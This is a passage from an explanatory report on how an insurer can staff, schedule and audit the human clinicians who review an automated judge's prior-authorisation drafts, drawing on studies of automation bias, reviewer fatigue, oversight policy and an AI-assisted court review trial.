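Here $\pi$ is the share of all drafts that are faulty, $R$ is the share of faulty drafts that go to review, and $b$ is the share of all drafts that go to review. Suppose the triggers flag 800 of the 7,500 draft approvals and reviewers find that 300 of them are faulty. The sample of the other 6,700 contains three errors, or 1%, which suggests 67 faulty approvals among those 6,700. The triggers would then have caught 300 of about 367 faulty approvals, or 82%. If the error rate among the unflagged approvals were at its upper limit of 2.6%, the triggers would have caught only about 64%.

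These estimates are valid only if the cases to check are chosen at random. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method that combines model judgments with random human checks. In one test, all the judges were wrong on the same items, about 8% of the total, and the method remained valid because it relied on the human checks. If the insurer had let a model choose which accepted cases to check, the insurer could have missed the errors that the models share.

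The result also depends on who or what wrote the drafts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates do not generally carry over from one agent to another. If the insurer replaces the program that writes its drafts, it should start a new count, even if it keeps the same judge.

Reviewers should record what kinds of errors they find as well as how many. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that researchers checked a random 20% of their automated judges' verdicts and confirmed 261 of 272 (96%). The other 11 involved small differences in severity, and none changed whether a claim was judged supported or unsupported. Eleven reversed verdicts would have produced the same agreement rate but been much more serious. The researchers compared each item with the recorded verdict, which may have made agreement more likely.

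A good result on a small test should not be treated as a guarantee. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system that looks for audit risks in US company filings. The system handled 258 of 310 filings automatically and got five of those wrong (1.94%), but the true error rate could be about 4%. It also failed a separate statistical test that the developers had set for certifying it, so they issued no certificate.

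### How many reviewers the insurer needs

Suppose the insurer's drafts deny 2,500 of the 10,000 monthly requests, a rate at the top of the range KFF found. The triggers flag 1,000 of these denials and 800 draft approvals, for a total of 1,800 flagged cases. People review these, the other 1,500 denials, and 300 cases chosen at random, or 3,600 cases in all. A second person independently reads 360 of them, for reasons explained below.

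| Why a person reads the case | Readings | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 2,500 | 625 |
| Approval with a contradiction | 350 | 87.5 |
| Approval with an unsupported citation | 250 | 62.5 |
| Approval on which the judge abstained | 200 | 50 |
| Random check | 300 | 75 |
| Second reading | 360 | 90 |
| Total | 3,960 | 990 |

If each reviewer can spend 110 hours a month reading cases, the insurer needs nine reviewers. If one of them is ill for a month, a backlog of 440 readings will build up, and the others will have no spare time to clear it.

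The estimate of 800 flagged approvals is also probably too low. Xu's check for mixed evidence wrongly flagged 21 of 100 clear claims. At that rate, it could add about 1,575 needless reviews, which would take 394 hours and require three to four more people. The insurer should measure its own false alarm rate before deciding how many people to hire.

If each reading took four minutes, the total would fall to 264 hours, and three reviewers could do the work. But in four minutes a clinician can do little more than read the draft and the judge's reasons. It takes longer to open the doctor's letter, the discharge note and the policy clause, and then write a conclusion. Many of the 2,500 denials would get only a quick sign-off, which doesn't count as review under some laws.

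Suppose 10% of the 3,600 cases have a wrong draft decision. If reviewers correct 60% of those when they spend 15 minutes on each case, but only 30% when they spend four, the faster pace leaves 108 more wrong decisions a month. The drop to 30% is a guess, but the insurer can measure the real figure by planting known faults in some files and timing the reviewers.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, then realised they could not finish. They described feeling frustrated, stressed, bored or useless.

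### Sending a person to part of a case

Reviewers might save time by concentrating on the parts of a case where their judgment adds most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this dispatching. An AI system scores every factor in a case, a person assesses only a few, and a formula combines the two. In its simplest version, the value of asking a person about factor $j$ is

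$$\beta_j^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

$H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgment that the AI scores cannot predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part affects the outcome. For example, suppose clinicians' judgments about whether a patient completed physiotherapy have an unpredictable variance of 0.20 and an effect of 0.5. Their value is then 0.5² × 0.20 = 0.05. Judgments about how clearly the doctor wrote the referral may have a higher unpredictable variance, 0.30, but if their effect is 0.1, their value is only 0.1² × 0.30 = 0.003.

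A large gap between AI and human scores is a poor reason to involve a person. If the AI scores every case one point too low, adding one point to each score corrects the error. A person adds more when the AI gives nearly the same score to cases that people would tell apart.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects and tried to predict each paper's average review score. Predictions based only on GPT-5-mini's scores were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 for human judgments on all ten. Choosing aspects at random, or choosing those where the AI system and people seemed likely to disagree most, was clearly worse.

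The best three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is, and how much it matters. A fixed list therefore worked as well as the formula. An insurer might also find that a short standard list of questions for each treatment is enough.

The researchers had a language model extract the human judgments in this study from existing reviews. Those reviews also supplied the scores to be predicted, so the results are probably too favourable. The researchers make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the whole paper to judge even one aspect of it. Someone reviewing a patient's record also has to read all of it to judge one aspect.

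The formula also never selected ethics. Only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so it hardly affected the predictions. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such factors, whatever the formula selects, and that they fully review a random share of cases. At the insurer, people should always check for signs of an emergency. When an approval is flagged, dispatching could help the clinician start with the disputed condition. It should not limit what she reads before a denial, since she has to consider the patient's whole situation.

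### When the queue is too long

Some months will bring more cases than nine reviewers can read. With 4,200 cases instead of 3,600, the insurer would be 150 reviewing hours short. The easiest response is to lower the judge's confidence threshold, so that the software accepts more verdicts and sends fewer cases to reviewers.

There is a serious argument for sending reviewers fewer cases when they are busy. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat the review team as a queue in which each new case delays those behind it. They prove that, to minimise total cost, the software should accept riskier verdicts as the backlog grows. In their simulation of an overloaded content moderation team, the severe error rate was 2.5% with a threshold that responded to both the backlog and the model's reliability, and 40.9% with the best fixed threshold. But the fixed threshold probably sent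 people very little work, since their queue averaged only 0.22 cases. Saketos and colleagues also find that the best rule sends fewer cases to experts as their queue fills.

Both models assume that reviewers are always right and that an organisation can measure the harm from delay and the harm from error on one scale. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the software has to decide the case without review. An insurer that worked this way would let software settle a patient's case because that day's queue was full.

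Wang and Rachev also point out that no threshold can help if the cases people must review take more hours than the staff have. Either the queue keeps growing or the organisation breaks its own safety rule. The insurer's denials alone need 625 hours, and its five reviewers have 550. They would fall further behind every month even if the insurer accepted every draft approval and dropped all random checks and second readings.

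The insurer has three better options:

- Delay cases that can wait. Reviewers take urgent requests first, and the insurer tells the other patients and their doctors how long the decision will take. Since a delay can itself harm a patient, this works only for a short peak.
- Add staff. Sharing 150 extra hours among nine people would mean almost 17 more hours each, which invites mistakes, so the insurer needs trained clinicians it can call on.
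- Narrow the judge's use. The insurer can stop using it for the treatments that produce the most flags and return those requests to the team that handled them before, if that team has time. It can also stop requiring prior approval for a treatment it almost always approves, which removes those cases altogether.

If the insurer still wants a lower threshold for busy periods, it should calibrate that threshold in advance, confirm that it meets the same error limit, and record when it is in use. If a manager lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 without these steps, the tested error limit no longer applies, and the random sample may take weeks to reveal the resulting errors. Cutting the sample would save 75 hours but remove the insurer's only measure of the errors that nobody flags.

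Reserve staff also matter because the insurer should send more cases to people when random checks show that the judge has become less reliable. Wang and Rachev recommend this too, and the increase will often come when the queue is already long.

### Balanced assignment

Balanced assignment means allocating the queued cases so that difficulty, workload, case type and reviewer pairings are evenly spread. Without it, the quickest reviewers may take the easy files if they choose for themselves, or a manager may give all the difficult ones to the most patient clinician.

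Nine reviewers can form 36 different pairs (9 × 8 ÷ 2). If each pair reads the same ten cases, the insurer gets 360 double-read cases. Each reviewer belongs to eight pairs, so each reads 80 shared cases. Each also reads 360 cases alone, for a total of 440 cases, or 110 hours. Over 21 working days, that is about 21 cases a day.

To make the shared cases resemble the queue, the software can give each pair about seven denials, two flagged approvals and one random check. It should choose the cases at random within each type. Neither reviewer should know that a case is shared or see the other's conclusion. Reviewers also shouldn't be able to tell which cases are random checks, because they may expect a case to be fine if they know the software has already accepted it. If the draft decision is hidden at first, a random check looks like one of the 1,500 denials with no flag.

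*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to balance the types of case. The benchmark tests whether models state all the grounds for decisions based on written rules, and software labels each response as complete or incomplete. To check the labels, three senior legal experts independently reviewed the same 720 responses, 180 from each of four tasks and 120 from each of six models.

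The experts' majority view matched the software's label in 87.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.739. But agreement was 97.8% on contracts and only 79.4% on basketball transactions. A sample of mostly contracts would have made the software look much better than it was on the other tasks.

Results from a balanced sample need to be weighted by case type before they can describe an unbalanced caseload. If 70% of an organisation's cases resembled the basketball transactions and 10% resembled each of the other three types, expected agreement would be about 82.5%. The insurer has to make the same adjustment if it oversamples rare treatments.

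In the *RGDT-Bench* audit, all three experts read everything, so there were no pairs to balance. This gives the best comparison between reviewers, but it took 2,160 readings, which at 15 minutes each would occupy almost five of the insurer's nine reviewers for a month. Double-reading one case in ten is a compromise that takes less time.

### Hard cases or a harsh reviewer

Suppose one clinician refuses 75% of her cases, while her colleagues refuse 65%. She may be stricter, or she may have had weaker requests. The shared cases can show which. If she refused 60 of her 80 shared cases and her partners refused 52 of the same 80, weaker requests cannot explain the difference, because both sides read the same files. If her partners refused 59, her requests were probably weaker.

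She needs several partners for this to work. If she shared all 80 cases with one colleague, the insurer could tell that the two differed but not which of them was unusual. With eight partners, she is probably the unusual one if she differs from all of them, but if she differs from only one, it is probably that colleague.

A statistical model can use all the pairs at once. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one from educational testing, called the many-facet Rasch model, to separate the quality of a text from the severity of the person or model scoring it. For a simple choice between approving and refusing, it reduces to

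$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{refuse})} = \theta_i - \rho_r$$

where $\theta_i$ is the strength of request $i$ and $\rho_r$ is the severity of reviewer $r$. A request with a strength of 1 has a 73% chance of approval from a reviewer with a severity of 0, and a 50% chance from one with a severity of 1. This simple version assumes that a reviewer is equally strict about everything. Someone who is harsh on genetic tests and lenient on scans would look average, so the insurer should also compare reviewers within each type of case.

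One month is too short to judge any reviewer. In the example, suppose the clinician refused 12 shared cases that her partners did not, and they refused four that she did not. If they were all equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so finding one by chance among nine reviewers would not be surprising. If the pattern continued for three months, with 36 cases against 12, chance would be a very poor explanation.

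Even then, the stricter reviewer may be right. The shared cases show only that reviewers differ, so the insurer needs a separate procedure to decide which reading to follow. It should also compare reviewers' reasons, because two clinicians who both refuse a scan for different reasons may well disagree about the next one. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), two people independently labelled 20 cases about whether a document was up to date. They agreed on the decision in 80% of cases but on the exact set of deciding clauses in only 15%, though they were not lawyers and the sample was small.

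### Fatigue, distress and performance ratings

A reviewer's accuracy can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of the scans without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.7% in the late morning. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because time of day is not the same as hours worked. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy at labelling simple photographs fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though all nine had passed the attention checks.

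Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. Their software counts how many cases a person has handled and sets upper and lower limits on the total. Mou and colleagues' software tracks the person's recent accuracy. Both send more cases to the machine as the person tires, and both did better than methods that assumed constant human accuracy, although the researchers only simulated the tired experts. The insurer cannot hand a denial back to the automated judge, so it should give the case to a fresh reviewer or leave it until the next morning.

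A daily limit, regular breaks and a random reading order are simple precautions. Without a random order, reviewers might always leave complex cases until last.

Distressing cases, such as files describing dying children or violent injuries, need their own daily limit, because reviewers with equal monthly totals can still get several in one day. Suppose 180 of the 3,960 readings are distressing, or 20 for each reviewer. If the software assigned them at random, someone would get four or more in a day two or three times a month. The software can cap them at two a day for each reviewer. Reviewers should also be able to pass one on without giving a reason, and to talk to someone afterwards on paid time.

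The mix of cases also affects reviewers' morale. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, a participant who looked only for answers that had been given too many marks felt bad about always taking marks away. Another, who tried to save students from failing unfairly, had a better experience. Participants also wanted to discuss odd cases with colleagues. The group was small and mostly made up of students and early-career researchers, but these two experiences suggest that no clinician should spend all month confirming refusals.

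Ratings based on speed or on agreement with the judge would undo much of this. A reviewer with long, contradictory files will look slow, and one who catches the judge's mistakes will look uncooperative. If the insurer compares reviewers at all, it should use shared cases from several months, adjust for case type, and let reviewers see and challenge the files used in the comparison.

### When to depart from an even split

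Avoiding conflicts of interest takes priority over spreading cases evenly. A clinician should not review a request from her own patient, a relative or a clinic in which she has a financial stake, or hear an appeal against her own refusal. The software should exclude her before it assigns the case, because by the time she could withdraw she would already have read the file. Spreading cases evenly will not help if the whole team has a conflict, as it can when the insurer pays bonuses for refusals.

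Expertise is the other good reason. A physiotherapy specialist may be the wrong person to decide on a genetic test, and the rules for Medicare Advantage plans require reviewers to have expertise suited to the service. If only three of the nine reviewers can assess genetic tests, those three get all the genetic test cases and fewer of the others, so that all nine work equal hours.

The three specialists form only three pairs, so each pair needs more shared cases for a useful comparison. If only one reviewer can handle a treatment, the insurer cannot tell whether she is harsh or her cases are hard, so it should pay an outside specialist to read some of her cases independently.

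## What reviewers miss, and what access to the sources changes

The insurer queues doubtful cases for trained clinicians, who have 15 minutes for each. This protects patients only if the clinicians notice what is wrong. In some experiments people followed most of a machine's mistakes, while in others its help made them faster and more accurate.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers control the machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

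| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that no patient's care depended on these readings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in systems doctors use in practice.

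The objection about the error rate is weaker for a review queue. In the earlier example, 300 of the insurer's 800 flagged approvals were faulty, an even higher rate, because the checks are designed to select bad drafts. The insurer's clinicians would know that these drafts had been flagged, whereas the radiologists had just seen the software get ten cases right in a row. The 1,500 denials without a flag are closer to the radiologists' situation, since nothing warns the clinician when one is wrong.

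An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. But if the insurer's clinicians are affected similarly, they may be less likely to read the physiotherapist's discharge note when the automated judge overlooks it.

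Specialist training can protect people from bad advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or contradicted it. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of those with a misleading one. In the cancer cases, their accuracy was 92% with sound estimates and 48% with misleading ones. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right about 90% of the time with either kind of estimate.

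These residents may have done better than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists because they worked from written findings. A trained reader can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit a description of a suspicious lump. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves, so the evidence against the suggestion was less obvious. But the studies differ in many other ways, and both were small.

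General training in AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Both groups could consult a language model's suggestions on six cases, but for one group the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The physicians exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the model. Since no untrained physicians took part, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the damage.

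### Questioning the machine

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people more opportunity to challenge a chatbot. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Each of 192 participants received four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They answered each question themselves before discussing it with the chatbot, which they knew was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

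Participants got about 55% of the questions right alone and 71% after discussing them with the chatbot. They would have got 75% by copying the chatbot's original answers. Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right after the discussion. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the discussion, so fewer than 72 participants caught the error themselves. Most of the other 52 succeeded by drawing out contradictions or by piecing together the answer from several questions.

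Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They moved less towards its original answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, though the accuracy result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no significant overall benefit in the main tests.

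In a second study, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right, those without it got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Time and web access did not make up for their lack of expertise in the subject.

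### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that a rule requiring human review may do harm if reviewers cannot catch the system's errors. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require, because people follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and give extra weight to whatever it emphasises.

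The harm comes from the false sense of security. Because a person will check its results, officials may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, and they can blame that person when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

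Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision to let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be reliable enough to justify that influence.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency would have to publish this evidence and get approval after public review. This is a good rule for the insurer too. If its judge is too unreliable to use without clinicians, the insurer needs evidence that clinicians catch its mistakes, which their signatures don't provide.

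Green's argument does not show that review is always futile. Many of the examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check against a file. Green also accepts that better design might improve oversight. A study in Los Angeles tested one such design on decisions where the evidence was in the file.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which may let the creditor take part of the person's wages. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so the court's own check is often their only protection. The court manually reviews up to 30,000 of these requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's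 research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time they must check more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds a page.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts. At least three trained law students checked each case independently, for an average of 14 minutes, and the researchers used the majority view.

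- In 4% of cases, the court should have refused judgment, for instance because the claim was too old or an essential document was missing.
- In 10%, it should have reduced the amount.
- In 32%, it should have required the debt buyer to correct errors first.

The sample included 92 cases that the researchers had picked from all requests for judgment, without regard to the outcome. The court had refused none of them, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

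#### The assistant

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each requirement, software retrieves the most relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 extracts the quotations and tables that matter. The software looks for each extract in the original filing and discards any it can't find. The model then uses the remaining extracts to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

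To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had them each review 12 cases, in at most ten minutes per case. Everyone had the full files and a checklist. A randomly chosen group also had the assistant's recommendations and linked passages. That group was 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% versus 88%) and 25.9% faster.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
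|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

The clearest gains were on the first three requirements, where students had to search many pages for a fact that was easy to confirm once found.

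Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether students caught defective cases, because most cases met most requirements. In the 11 reviews where the case had a defect serious enough for refusal, students caught eight without the assistant and nine with it. In the 18 reviews where the debt buyer had asked for too much, they caught 11 without it and 17 with it. Assisted students did slightly worse on debtors' addresses, catching 12 of 19 defects instead of 13. Much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. Among cases without minor errors, the share that students correctly accepted rose from 69% to 82% with the assistant.

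#### Over-reliance and other limits

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But for several requirements, they followed some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from correct recommendations.

The students were new to the work, while court attorneys often have months of experience. They also had more than twice the attorneys' average time and a checklist that is not part of the court's standard procedure and may itself have improved accuracy. A session of a few hours can't show whether reviewers would start to trust the assistant too much over several months. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

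The trial also can't separate the effect of the linked passages from that of the recommendations, because no group received only one of them. Worledge and colleagues cite some evidence from an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

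### Why the results differ

The effort of checking probably explains part of the difference. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can click the link and see the date, but a radiologist who receives a suggested category has to interpret the whole image to check it.

Sánchez suggests a similar explanation for the different results of two medical trials. In a Swedish breast-screening programme, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and the people reading the scans could check a suspicious area by looking at it. In the other trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. To tell whether GPT-4's conclusion was right, physicians had to do much of the diagnostic reasoning themselves. Neither trial tested this explanation.

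Reviewers' expertise also matters. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that non-specialists would find difficult. When they reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, they found that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not. A clinician who knows nothing about genetic tests may be no better at checking the judge's verdict on one than the freelancers were at checking GPT-4 on surgery.

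The studies also report different quantities. Dratsch's most striking figures cover only wrong suggestions, while the Los Angeles average covers all recommendations, about 93% of which were correct. Suppose that 7% of verdicts are wrong and that these lower reviewers' accuracy by 32 percentage points, as the AI's misses did in the eye-tracking study. The average loss is then only 2.2 points. A gain of 2.4 points on the other 93% would cancel it, and the insurer would see no harm in its overall figures. It therefore has to measure reviewers' accuracy separately for cases where the judge is wrong.

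Reviewers do not necessarily defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians whose patients had first used a chatbot and the notes of other physicians. But similar notes do not show how the physicians would have responded to a serious error.

### What reviewers need to see

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a person needs to oversee a machine. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to intervene. A clinician who receives only a summary lacks the information she needs, however skilled she is.

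For each case, the insurer should give its clinicians four kinds of access:

- Full documents. The clinician can open every original, because software can misread a date when it converts a scan into text.
- Highlighted passages. Each citation opens the source at the exact words, with the author and date visible.
- Evidence on both sides. The clinician sees opposing passages together, as with the two notes about physiotherapy. If the software finds nothing on one side, it lists the documents it searched.
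- Missing records. The clinician can ask a clinic for a specific document, such as physiotherapy notes from March to May, and see whether it has arrived.

Highlights can also mislead. If the software highlights the letter but not the discharge note, the reviewer may stop reading after the letter, just as the breast-screening readers looked less at cancers that had no prompt. The insurer can test this by putting the decisive fact in a passage the software has not highlighted and counting how many clinicians find it.

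The source passages should be more prominent than the judge's written explanation. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanations that help a user verify an answer from those that only describe how the machine supposedly reached it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends separating evidence from inference and showing conflicting sources instead of quietly reconciling them. For example, the reviewer's screen should label "sessions on 9 and 16 March" as evidence and "the patient abandoned treatment" as an inference.

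#### Access and privacy

A patient's full record may contain details that have nothing to do with a spinal scan, such as notes from psychotherapy or a past pregnancy. But if the insurer gives the clinician only the pages that software selects as relevant, she can't discover what it missed.

One solution is to show the clinician the relevant documents in full and list the others by type, date and department. She can open anything on the list after recording a short reason, without asking a manager. Having to ask would discourage her from looking, and the insurer's savings from refusals might influence the manager's answer. She can access only the cases assigned to her, and her access ends when the case and any appeal are closed. The system logs what she opens, and a privacy officer checks the logs for unusual patterns.

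Requests for missing records should be narrow too. If the only question is how many sessions the patient attended, the clinic can send an attendance log instead of her full record. A clinician who needs to know why the patient stopped attending can ask for the treatment notes. Reviewers should not paste any of this material into an outside chatbot.

### Showing the verdict first, later or never

Showing reviewers the verdict first saves the most time, and in Los Angeles it was associated with higher accuracy. But it also exposes them to automation bias before they have formed a view. Green mentions research in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

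Giving their own answer first only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by an AI. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, all participants did this before talking to the chatbot. After the discussion, the average probability they assigned to the chatbot's original answer still rose from 53% to 81%. They had little other information, whereas a clinician can return to the patient's file.

Hiding the verdict permanently gives the cleanest measure of what people can do alone, but it deprives reviewers of useful warnings. In Los Angeles, students without the assistant missed seven of the 18 excessive claims, while those with it missed one.

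| When the reviewer sees the verdict | Main advantage | Main risk | Use at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with linked passages | Quick search for facts in long files | The reviewer follows a wrong verdict or overlooks what it leaves out | Simple facts that a passage can settle, such as whether a membership was active |
| Later, after a written conclusion | An independent view, then a chance to catch something missed | Extra time, and reviewers may still give in without good reason | Medical denials and cases with conflicting evidence |
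| Never | An uncontaminated measure of errors | The reviewer cannot benefit when the judge is right | Random checks, second readings and calibration samples |

When reviewing a medical denial, the clinician can change her written conclusion after seeing the judge's verdict, but she has to identify the evidence that persuaded her. "I had missed the hospital's note of 2 April" is enough, but citing the judge's 97% confidence is not.

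In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used a similar order with 50 physicians. Each answered questions about a video of a patient with chest pain, then reconsidered those answers after reading GPT-4's advice. An organisation that records both answers can count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

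Even if reviewers never see the automated judge's verdict, software can compare it with their conclusion afterwards. If the two differ, someone should look at the case again before the insurer closes it. Otherwise, hiding the verdict to keep the measurement unbiased could leave the patient with a wrong decision.

Dratsch suggested other remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities helps only if the automated judge is well calibrated. Reviewers also need enough time and the power to disagree before it is fair to hold them accountable. Otherwise, they become the convenient scapegoats Green describes.

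### Signs of an empty review

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot exercise independent judgment in practice. They suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers override or escalate a recommendation, and how many planted errors they find, though each measure can be misleading on its own.

#### Reading times

A reviewer who signs a refusal after 20 seconds can't have read a long file, but a short review can still be accurate. The time savings in Los Angeles imply that students with the assistant needed a little over four minutes for the seven requirements, close to the court attorneys' average for a whole case. The students got about 94% of the requirements right.

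The insurer should therefore compare reading time with the length of the file and check which documents the reviewer opened. Forty refusals in a row that each took almost the same time would be suspicious, as would a refusal for lack of physiotherapy by a reviewer who never opened the physiotherapy notes. A long reading time is weak evidence of careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch.

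#### Overrides

An override is a decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. An override rate near zero is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate. Sánchez warns that a high rate can also be misleading, because it may reflect tired reviewers who have stopped taking the alerts seriously.

The rate is easier to interpret alongside an independent estimate of how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a clinician reads 440 cases in a month and overrides the judge in three. If separate checks show that 1% of the verdicts are wrong, her cases should include about four errors, so three overrides may be excellent work. If 10% are wrong, they should include about 44, and she has missed at least 41. In Los Angeles, six of the 92 requests had serious defects, so a court that caught even half of them would have refused three.

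Overrides also have to be right. If a manager demands that clinicians disagree with 5% of verdicts, they will meet the quota, but patients may get worse decisions. The insurer should have other clinicians examine a sample of overrides and a sample of agreements without knowing which are which.

#### Planted errors

Planted errors are the most direct test. The insurer copies closed cases, replaces the patients' names and introduces a known fault, such as a clause from the wrong policy or a discharge note that contradicts the draft. The files look like ordinary work, but the software prevents any decision on them from reaching a patient or clinic. Reviewers know that the insurer runs these tests and counts them as normal working time, but they don't know which files are tests.

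The insurer can measure automation bias by showing the judge's wrong verdict in some of these files and hiding it in others. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 faults when the verdict is hidden and 15 of 30 when they see it first. The catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, a gap chance would rarely produce if the files were equally difficult and assigned at random. Some of the files should be sound cases that the judge wrongly rejects, or reviewers could score well by finding fault with every file.

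A small test gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The insurer should use the results mainly to find which errors the whole team misses.

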